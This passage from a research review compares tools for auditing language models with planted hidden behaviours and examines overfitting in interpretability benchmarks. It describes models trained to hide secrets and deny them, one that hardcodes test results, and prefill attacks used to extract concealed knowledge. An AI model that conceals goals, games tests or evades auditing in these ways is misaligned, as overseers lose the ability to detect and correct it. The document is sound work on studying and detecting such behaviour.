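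The model's explanation beats the gradient tool by 6.0 points when the explanation is true, but the order reverses when it is false, and the gradient tool leads by 4.5 points. The uncertainty of each difference is about 3 points. RelP also clearly beats a false explanation, but a true explanation's 2.4-point lead over RelP is too small to show that it is better. Among the white-box tools, RelP and the gradient come first and second in every condition. The other four never beat the examples alone by more than half a point.

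The tree search takes a vote among decision trees that fit the ten examples, without using the model's internals, and it scores within 0.2 points of RelP when explanations are false. Its input includes the fact that the rule is a decision tree, which gives it an advantage. Still, much of RelP's accuracy gain seems to be available from a better analysis of the same examples.

RelP has a larger lead in identifying which fields matter. When models had no training in explanation, the investigator's rule named the relevant fields with an F1 score of 78.4% using RelP, 68.0% using the tree search and 61.6% using the examples alone. To find out why the other tools help so little, the researchers analysed the scores that several tools gave to fields in the car scenario. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variance in RelP's scores, 19% in the gradient's and 2% in the logit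 lens's. Almost half of the variance in the logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored, so its output would look much the same for a model with a different rule.

The design probably favours attribution methods, because every possible cause is a labelled part of the prompt. These methods would not have such a clear list of candidates if the behaviour depended on something less explicit, such as the user's apparent expertise.

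### Hidden behaviours without a fixed format

In the benchmark from Sheshadri and colleagues, the investigator has a less defined task because it doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look for. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with the target model, writes up to 25,000 tokens and then makes its ten guesses. The researchers ran this 16 times for each target with ordinary chat alone (the default), and with each of 12 tools added.

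Four of these are simple black-box tools. Prefilling writes the start of the target's reply, user sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion removes the chat format. The fourth supplies summaries of conversations that Petri, another auditing agent, has held with the target. The five white-box tools are SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. The last three tools are "scaffolded" versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the target's responses at once.

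The scaffolded tools did best overall, and activation oracles were the best white-box tool, but the ranking varied between behaviours. One target was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The default investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 using SAEs, 14 using activation oracles and 15 using scaffolded prefilling or text completion. No white-box tool helped identify targets that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, but scaffolded user sampling found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another. When these two targets wrote the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

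The SAE result on regulation needs some caution because the researchers had adjusted the SAE tool's filter on 12 models, including this one. The comparison between black-box and white-box tools is also uneven. A single scaffolded call can return 100 responses on a subject the investigator chooses, and these don't count towards the investigator's token limit. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools always return results for the same 50 general prompts. Some of the black-box lead may therefore come from having more samples that are better targeted. *Pando* avoids this problem by using the same ten inputs for every tool.

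Success rates depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The average across tools was highest, at 51.3%, on models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents and then learned not to confess by imitating cleaned-up replies. It was lowest, at 22.2%, on models that learned the behaviour from example conversations and were then trained not to confess with KTO, which gives the model denials to imitate and confessions to avoid. These figures come from the revised benchmark, for which the researchers retrained the KTO models after finding that a data error had taught those models to invent user messages.

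Text completion worked particularly well on the document-trained models, presumably because it resembles their training. On the hardest models, 9 of the 12 tools scored below the default, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. But each success rate comes from 14 models with 16 runs each, so chance alone makes it uncertain by up to about 5 points. The tools that work on easier targets clearly lose their advantage on these models, but scoring a few points below the default doesn't show that they do harm. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that white-box tools help mainly on easier targets.

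### Secret words, instructions and user attributes

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking of black-box and white-box tools reversed depending on the secret. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying having it. The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. The User Gender model assumes that the user is a man or, in another version, a woman. The third model follows an instruction written in the prompt in Base64, a simple encoding. The first two are versions of Gemma 2 9B, and the third is a version of Llama 3.3 70B.

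The investigator is a small language model that receives a single exchange with the target, a tool's output and the type of secret to look for, and cannot converse with the target itself. It gets one guess, or five for the encoded instruction. The hardest prompts ask for the secret directly, and if the target refuses, its reply contains no information about the secret.

On these prompts, the two prefilling techniques succeeded over 90% of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instruction. One starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", and the other makes the model complete a message from the user that reveals the secret. White-box tools did better than the exchange alone but worse than prefilling, partly because a model can refuse without using its secret, which may then leave no sign in the activations. For Taboo, the order reversed, and the logit lens and SAEs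 did best.

Taboo and User Gender both use Gemma 2 9B, so this reversal can't come from a difference in the underlying model. Cywiński and colleagues attribute it to Taboo's training, which strongly suppressed one English word. Prefilling worked notably better when they asked for the word in another language. A prefill attack fails if the model can't write the word, but the logit lens reads the activations before the model suppresses the word.

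This also helps explain why the logit lens did well on Taboo and added nothing in *Pando*. The Taboo secret is a word missing from the prompt, so seeing it in the activations is enough to solve the task. In the decision-tree models, the names of all ten fields are already in the prompt, and the investigator needs to know which ones affect the answer. Neither the secret-knowledge study nor AuditBench tested gradient attribution, so it is unknown whether it would also outperform other methods on their tasks.

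### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

A planted behaviour may also be easier to see in the activations than a natural one. Training on thousands of texts about a single subject can make a model represent that subject all the time, even when it is irrelevant. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

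δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

They then converted δ into words and also added it to the model's activations to see what the model wrote. In a model trained on false facts about baking, δ corresponded to words such as "Culinary", and adding δ made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist.

An investigator based on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best black-box investigator, which could send 50 prompts. The investigator with the activation differences still reached 82% without sending any prompts. The black-box investigator did well on Taboo models, which openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game.

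To test whether narrow training data caused the traces, the researchers mixed unrelated web text into the data for three small models. Adding just one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of both, no investigator's average grade rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general subject. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so a weaker planted behaviour could explain some of the change. In the other two models, the traces shrank even though learning suffered much less.

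Another experiment supports the explanation that the models overfitted by constantly representing the subject of their fine-tuning. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations along δ with its value in the original model, all three models predicted their fine-tuning documents less well, and two of them predicted unrelated text better. Models with broad chat training showed little or no trace.

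These experiments give good evidence that narrow training can make tools that look for unusual content in activations seem better than they are. With equal mixing, these tools lost their lead because every investigator did badly, so the experiments don't show that removing the traces would put black-box tools ahead.

Traces could also explain some of the results on other planted models. The Taboo training data was 300 conversations with hints and 150 refusals, all about the guessing game, so the success of white-box tools there may partly reflect narrow training. In AuditBench, the document-trained models learned from 40,000 documents about the planted behaviour. The conversation-trained models learned from 3,000 demonstrations mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations, the same one-to-one ratio that nearly removed the traces in the other study. White-box tools may therefore do worse on conversation-trained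 models because of the mixing rather than the conversations themselves. Adding an equal amount of unrelated text to the document-trained models' training data would test this.

### From a tool's output to the investigator's answer

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues showed that good evidence from a tool doesn't always help an investigator. They did this by scoring the tools' outputs separately from the full audit. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a fixed set of outputs from a tool and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour without talking to the target model. In another, a classifier was given the planted behaviour and judged whether each output was strong evidence for it. These tests are easier than an audit in some respects, since the researchers chose the prompts, and recognising evidence for a known behaviour is simpler than guessing the behaviour.

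Investigators often failed to use a good tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never called it. On document-trained models where the scaffolded version found behaviours reliably, the plain version found them in only about 15% of runs. Both versions get text the same way, so most of the difference must come from how often and how well the investigator prompts the target. When investigators used prefilling, they often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway.

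A tool can also draw attention away from better evidence. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default investigator did. Half of them pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that the default investigator almost never raised. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have. On the easiest group of targets, honesty steering scored 11 points below the default and Petri scored 5 below. Only the gap for honesty steering is clearly larger than chance variation.

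Cywiński and colleagues tested misleading output in a more controlled way by giving the investigator each white-box tool's results from the original model, which had never learned the secret. Success stayed the same or fell, except for the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. A tool that produces no relevant information can therefore rank below having no tool. *Pando* found a similar effect with false explanations. Investigators that read them included fields from the false rule in their answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

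How a tool presents its findings also matters. In the secret-knowledge experiments, investigators generally did better with a list of tokens than with written descriptions of SAE latents. Cywiński and colleagues point out that tokens are more direct evidence of secrets like these, while descriptions are broader and their usefulness depends heavily on their quality. An SAE's ranking below the logit lens on such a task may therefore reflect the descriptions as much as the latents.

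Even correct evidence may not lead investigators to the right hypothesis. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. SAEs showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code. They made the same kind of mistake with black-box evidence when they interpreted a clear description of steadily rising enthusiasm as flattery.

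An investigator can also need information that a tool doesn't report. For decision trees with four fields, RelP raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 34.0% to 56.7%, but raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. An investigator who knows which fields matter still has to work out the thresholds and how the fields combine, and a tree with four fields has 15 decision points. The tools rank in nearly the same order on both scores, but accuracy alone would make the best tool look much less informative than it is.

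## Tuning methods to public benchmarks and testbeds

A method can lead a public comparison without being better than its rivals. Its developers may have tried many versions and published the luckiest one, or adjusted the method until it suited the quirks of one testbed. The whole field may also have tested its ideas on the same few tasks, especially indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, and kept only the methods suited to them. Repeating the comparison with new random seeds exposes a lucky winner, but not the other two problems.

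### Picking the luckiest version

Suppose a researcher builds 20 equally good sparse autoencoders (SAEs), scores each once and reports the best. If the scores are normally distributed around the same true value, the best will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above it. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP) with 50 latents removed, Chanin measured a standard deviation of 0.021 when rescoring a single SAE. Luck alone should therefore produce an apparent gain of about 1.87 × 0.021 = 0.039, which is about 40% of that SAE's average score of 0.094.

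| Versions tried | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Expected lead on TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.068 |

Chanin's minimum difference for trusting two single scores, 0.083 on this metric, would rule out most of these false winners. But it assumes that the researcher chose the two SAEs before seeing any scores. If 0.021 is the true standard deviation, an SAE chosen in advance would beat an equally good one by 0.083 about 0.3% of the time. The best-scoring of 20 equally good SAEs would beat another by that much about 3.5% of the time.

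The gain from luck is smaller if the researcher uses the same random choices to score every version, because some of the errors then cancel. It is larger if the versions also come from different training runs, because 0.021 covers only randomness in scoring.

When the versions do differ in quality, the real share of the winner's lead is roughly the share of the variance in scores that comes from design. Among Chanin's four similar Matryoshka SAEs, design explained 9% of the variance in spurious correlation removal (SCR) with ten latents removed, so a researcher who picked the best single score could expect only about 9% of its lead over the average to remain after retraining. For the best probing metric, the figure is 27%. Both percentages are rough because Chanin trained each design only three times.

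The remedy is to score the winner again with new seeds and report only the new scores. If the 20 versions are equally good, the expected gain falls to zero. Averaging five runs of every version before choosing only reduces the gain from 0.039 to about 0.017.

AI agents make this problem worse because they can try many more versions than people. In a comment on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), a researcher described using AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, to improve probes. A large early gain came from "climbing randomness", so the team reported its main results on held-out data. The commenter also pointed to another automated project whose last listed improvement was a change of random seed.

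### Fitting a method to one testbed

A testbed score can be written as

score = q + t + e

Here q is the method's quality on language models, t is the advantage it gets from the testbed's peculiarities, and e is random error. Suppose 20 versions have the same q, while t has a standard deviation of 0.03 across versions and e has one of 0.021. The best score should be about 0.068 above the average. Rescoring the winner on many seeds removes e, but an expected gain of 0.046 remains. Rescoring all 20 versions on many seeds before choosing raises this to 0.056, because the researcher reliably picks the version with the largest t. The gain on language models is zero in every case, so extra seeds only make the researcher more confident in the mistaken belief that the winner is better on language models.

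Chanin's experiment with Claude shows how fast a method can be fitted to a testbed. Chanin asked Claude to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic data with 16,384 known features, and left it running overnight. By morning, the F1 score for detecting features had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97, matching supervised probes. The match between learned and true directions (MCC) rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

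One of Claude's changes came from a 2010 paper on a method called LISTA. The new encoder selects latents and subtracts their reconstruction from the activation. It then encodes the remainder, adds 0.3 times the result to the original latent values, and selects again. One round of correction worked best. With more than three rounds, or with a learned step size instead of the fixed 0.3, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well.

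Chanin reports that on language models the 0.3 setting "seems to break" and results with smaller steps are hard to distinguish from noise. The synthetic gain is unlikely to be luck, because scores on SynthSAEBench vary little between seeds. The new SAE is better on that data, and repeating the experiment there would confirm it. Chanin suspects that Claude optimised too closely for this one synthetic model.

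It is too early to say that the other changes fail on language models. Chanin thinks one of them, sorting Matryoshka latents by how often they fire, is almost certainly an improvement. But SAEBench is so noisy that testing a single change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing.

Bussmann had given Claude agents the same task two weeks earlier, and they reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different change. Their method switches off about a third of the active latents, those whose removal would do little harm to the reconstruction. Bussmann had not tested it on language models either. The F1 score is higher than that of the supervised probes, so small leads near the top of this scale are probably weak evidence about which design to use elsewhere. SynthSAEBench is still useful as the lower-bound test that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed.

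A further difficulty with InterpBench is that researchers can't be sure a realistically trained model learned the algorithm they intended. If they force it to learn that algorithm, the training or the algorithm may be unrealistic. A method could therefore score higher on InterpBench because it handles a side effect of the training better. For example, a developer could improve a gradient-based method's score by compensating for the unusually small gradients in these models, but the change might do nothing on a model with ordinary gradients. Researchers therefore have less reason to trust a higher score on InterpBench than on a benchmark of exam questions, where the correct answers don't depend on how the model was trained.

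### Hidden prompts in the 2025 shared task

Mueller and colleagues built several protections into MIB. They keep a private test set, whose IOI prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Two of the four main tasks, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA) and school science questions (ARC), had received little attention from interpretability researchers. They also warn against hill-climbing, or making repeated small changes and keeping those that raise the score.

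BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), a contest, tested these protections. Under its rules, the organisers scored entries on the private set and published the results on a leaderboard. Each team could submit twice a week for about 11 weeks, or around 22 times in total, so a team could in principle have benefited from luck even on hidden data.

The table compares the private-set scores of three entries with those of EAP-IG (inputs), the strongest baseline overall. Higher CPR (preference for the right answer) and lower CMD (distance from the full model's behaviour) are better.

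| Method | GPT-2, IOI (CPR / CMD) | Qwen-2.5, IOI (CPR / CMD) | Qwen-2.5, MCQA (CPR / CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Improved edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Isolating Path Effects | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the hybrid ensemble, which averages the edge scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a version of Edge Pruning that starts from EAP-IG's scores. Averaged over the three columns, the ensemble's CPR beat the baseline's by 0.21 on the public test set and by 0.24 on the private one, whose prompts were hidden. Its small advantage in CMD disappeared on the private set.

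Only CPR improved, probably because of how Mondorf and colleagues tuned the ensemble. For each model and task pair, they searched a space of about 17,000 settings for Edge Pruning and chose the one with the lowest CMD − CPR on validation data. CPR is usually between 1 and 2.5 and CMD is often below 0.1, so minimizing the difference mostly means raising CPR. Results on the hidden prompts confirm that the gain doesn't depend on particular names, but Mondorf and colleagues did not test the settings on a model or task they hadn't tuned for.

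The improved edge selection comes from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They made three changes to how a circuit is built from EAP-IG's scores. Bootstrapping recomputes each edge's score on resampled data and drops edges whose scores have an unstable sign. Another change fixes a minimum share of edges with positive scores. The last replaces the usual greedy search with an integer linear program, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score.

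Nikankin and colleagues used validation data to choose which changes to combine. Comparing their validation and public test results shows how much of the gain in CPR over the greedy search remained on the public test set.

| Model and task | Gain on validation data | Gain on public test data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.247 | 0.016 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.334 | 0.243 |
| Gemma 2, IOI | 0.000 | −0.164 |
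| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.109 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2, MCQA | 0.104 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2, ARC (Easy) | 0.088 | −0.019 |
| Average | 0.147 | 0.024 |

The gain shrank in all six rows, as one would expect if what the researchers selected had scored well partly by chance. But on GPT-2, the score of the greedy search, which they had not tuned, also fell from 2.93 on validation data to 2.49 on test data, so a systematic difference between the two sets of prompts may also have contributed.

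The method chosen for CMD used a different combination, with the share of positive edges tuned for each model and task. This tuning improved the validation score in only two of the six cases, both on Gemma. Those were also the only two cases where the method lost to the greedy search on the test set.

The official contest report makes some entries look slightly better than they were. In it, Arad and colleagues describe every score in their tables as coming from the private set, but their EAP-IG scores match those that Mondorf and colleagues list for the public set. In the report's tables, improved edge selection beats EAP-IG (inputs) on IOI in both GPT-2 and Qwen. Against EAP-IG's private-set scores, it ties on GPT-2, and on Qwen it trails slightly in CPR and ties in CMD.

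Gains also failed to carry over to some models. On MCQA in Llama 3.1, improved edge selection did worse than EAP-IG (inputs) on CMD (0.45 to 0.14), although it did better on CPR (1.22 to 1.05). Isolating Path Effects did much worse on Qwen than on GPT-2. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, had used IOI in GPT-2 to learn how important a path should be for their search to keep it. At one threshold, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in the human-found circuit and 47.6% of the edges. They relied on these results when they ran the method on Qwen, which has many more layers, and they suspect that it found too few edges there. If so, the poor result is due more to a threshold fitted to GPT-2 than to a flaw in scoring whole paths. A lower threshold on Qwen would test this.

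In the contest's other track, the task was to find the part of a model's activations that holds a particular variable. Only one team entered, and it added nonlinear steps to distributed alignment search (DAS), the best baseline. On Llama, the average success rate for changing a city's country rose from 58% to 70%. For carrying a one in addition, the new method's success rate was 53%, compared with 54% for DAS. The large gain came on RAVEL, the only dataset for which Arad and colleagues list no separate private test set. They also caution that a flexible nonlinear method can find variables that the model doesn't use, and testing on hidden prompts would not reveal this. Running the method on a model with random weights would be a better check.

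### Evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

Machine learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, and this has done less damage than many feared. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the classifiers stayed largely the same. Accuracy gains on the old images corresponded to larger gains on the new ones. If the newer classifiers had been fitted to the old test images, their advantage should have shrunk.

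In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues similarly found little sign of substantial overfitting in more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. Entrants in these contests can score their models repeatedly on one dataset before a hidden dataset decides the final ranking.

These results support using hidden prompts in interpretability, and the evidence from MIB is consistent with them. Most scores for its original methods changed little on the private set, and the hybrid ensemble kept its lead in CPR. There are three reasons to doubt that this reassurance extends much further.

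Luck can raise the best score more on a small test set than on a large one. ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 images, so the standard error for a classifier with 76% accuracy is about 0.2 points. The best of 20 equally good classifiers would gain at most about 0.4 points by luck. MIB's MCQA task has only 50 prompts in each test set. A percentage score based on 50 independent prompts has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 20 equally good methods would gain about 11 points by luck.

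Recht and colleagues collected new data with the same kinds of images and labels. The equivalent in interpretability is a new set of IOI prompts for GPT-2. Choosing a method by its testbed score and then applying it to a language model is a much larger change, closer to training a classifier on drawings and using it on photographs. For IOI circuits in MIB, rankings on the four trained models agreed closely with one another once exact patching was left out, but much less with the ranking on the known circuit. Reusing trained models may therefore be less dangerous than reusing a testbed.

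The ImageNet classifiers also varied widely in accuracy, and a ranking is hard to reverse when the gaps are large. Close variants of one SAE design rarely differ that much.

### A field that returns to the same tasks

A field can favor methods that got lucky or that suit one peculiar task, even if each team is careful. Researchers usually drop a new circuit discovery method if it fails on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, so nearly all published methods have passed the same test. Conmy et al., Syed et al., Hanna et al. and Bhaskar et al. all used it. The 2025 contest required three combinations of model and task, two of which used IOI.

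IOI has single-token answers, templated sentences, and clean and corrupted prompts that line up word for word. Other tasks may lack these features, and testing on IOI would not reveal that a method depends on them. The task can also shape how researchers design methods. Nikankin and colleagues explain why negative edges matter using the example of heads in the IOI circuit that reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Their rule about the share of positive edges needed a different setting for each model and task.

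Repeating a comparison in several papers adds little evidence about other tasks if every paper uses the same one. If a method has an advantage of 0.1 only on indirect object identification (IOI), five independent teams would each find it, and their average would still be 0.1. Readers could easily mistake this for five separate confirmations of a general advantage.

The hybrid ensemble's results match what one would expect if the field had tuned its methods to IOI in GPT-2. Its CPR was 29% above the baseline on that task and model, 9% above on IOI in Qwen and 3% above on MCQA in Qwen. But these are only three results, and the percentages may not be comparable because CPR has no upper limit.

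Nobody seems to have measured how far circuit discovery methods have overfitted to their standard tasks. Researchers could do so by copying the ImageNet experiment and running every published method on several tasks that no one has used before. If recent methods had a smaller advantage over older ones on the new tasks than on IOI, that would be good evidence of overfitting. MCQA and ARC were a start, but they are now public, and researchers are already tuning methods on them.

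### Agents that already know the answer

AI agents can now carry out parts of circuit analysis, and their training data may include the published results. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. The agent received the components of a known circuit and had to explain what each one did. It could read intermediate activations with the logit lens, swap activations between prompts, inspect attention patterns and write new prompts to test its hypotheses. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then judged which human explanation each of the agent's explanations matched.

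The researchers used six published analyses. Two of them studied IOI, and four used a GPT-2 model. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of experimental results and answered once.

When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the attention heads by layer and number and described their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. The contamination would have been easy to miss because, during the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, and some of its answers were wrong. On other tasks, Claude showed no clear recall but could guess plausible roles from the prompts.

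To measure how much the systems relied on evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · scrambled result

Accuracy on IOI changed little up to α = 0.7 and fell substantially above that. A system relying only on memory would have been unaffected, so both systems must have used the evidence. The stable scores at lower values of α are harder to interpret, because Claude could have relied on its memory or recognised the real pattern through the noise.

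This problem could make rankings of agents misleading. An agent whose underlying model has memorized more papers would score higher on published circuits but might have no advantage on new ones. Haklay and colleagues did not compare agents built from different models, so there is no evidence yet that rankings have reversed for this reason.

One partial remedy is to shuffle the attention heads within each layer, along with their weights. The model's output stays the same, but the agent can no longer rely on head numbers it remembers. It could still guess the heads' roles from the task, so a newly built transformer with an unpublished algorithm would be a stronger test. Older testbeds may be unsuitable because their answers are also public.

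Haklay and colleagues also found that the published answers can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier analysts had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for contradicting the published description.

They therefore propose a score that needs no human explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. The score runs from −1 to 1. On five tasks, expert groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average fell between the random and expert scores on every task. Remembering the published IOI grouping can still help an agent, since that grouping scores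 well, but the score no longer penalizes an agent for disagreeing with a published explanation.

### What each safeguard can detect

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds for the winner | A lucky choice among versions | Fitting to a testbed |
| Hidden prompts | Fitting to particular names or questions | Fitting to particular models or tasks |
| Held-out testbeds | Fitting to one testbed | Assumptions that all the testbeds share |
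| Sweeps of testbed settings | Rankings that depend on an unmeasured setting | Which setting is realistic |
| Random controls | Scores that are high without any real learning | Small differences between good methods |
| Oracle controls | Metrics that penalise the right answer | Unrealistic testbeds |
| Tests fixed in advance | Choosing the metric or threshold after seeing results | A poor choice of test |

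Held-out testbeds address a problem that extra seeds can't. If t is independent between testbeds and has a standard deviation of 0.03, as in the earlier example, the difference between two equally good methods on one new testbed would have a standard deviation of about 0.042, even with unlimited seeds. Averaging the difference over nine new testbeds would reduce this to 0.014. The number of testbeds therefore matters more than the number of prompts or runs on each one. Nine versions of SynthSAEBench would be less informative than nine independent testbeds, because all nine versions would be built on the assumption that concepts are directions.

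Sweeping the settings of an existing testbed takes less work than building a new one. Chanin's results for SCR differed so much between versions of the synthetic model that results from one version are not enough reason to trust SCR. Chanin planned to test Claude's SAE improvements on a similar range of synthetic models. A commenter suggested also having a second Claude search for reasonable settings under which the new SAE loses to the baselines. This would be a harder test than a fixed list of settings and would also show where the method stops working. Researchers still have to report the whole sweep, because reporting only the setting that matches their expectations would be another form of tuning.

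Random controls are most useful when they closely resemble the real test. As a negative control, Chanin also ran TPP on features that were probably too rare for the SAEs to learn. Scores on these features should not depend on how well an SAE had learned the common ones. With ten latents removed, TPP's correlation with MCC was −0.03 on common features and 0.42 on rare ones. With 100 removed, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.75. Someone who saw only the result for common features with 100 latents removed might have accepted TPP as a reasonable metric, but the control suggests that it responds to something else, perhaps to how SAEs mix features.

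An oracle control uses a method that is given the right answer. Chanin, for example, used a perfect SAE to expose a fault in SCR. Oracles can also show how much a method can still improve. An SAE with 4,096 latents and directions copied from the true features has an MCC of 1, but when Chanin gave an SAE the true feature activations and trained only its directions, MCC reached just 0.87. Claude's best SAE was already at 0.84, so further tuning of the encoder could raise its MCC only slightly.

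Fixing a test in advance prevents a more ordinary kind of selection, in which someone chooses the score and the models after seeing the results. The contest reported two scores for circuits, on up to 11 combinations of model and task, and the best method depended on the score. Someone choosing among these afterwards could find a favourable comparison for almost any entry. Naming the metric, the models, the number of seeds and the smallest difference that counts as a win in advance would prevent this. It would also make failures harder to explain away, as the preset standard did in the screening of AuditBench models.
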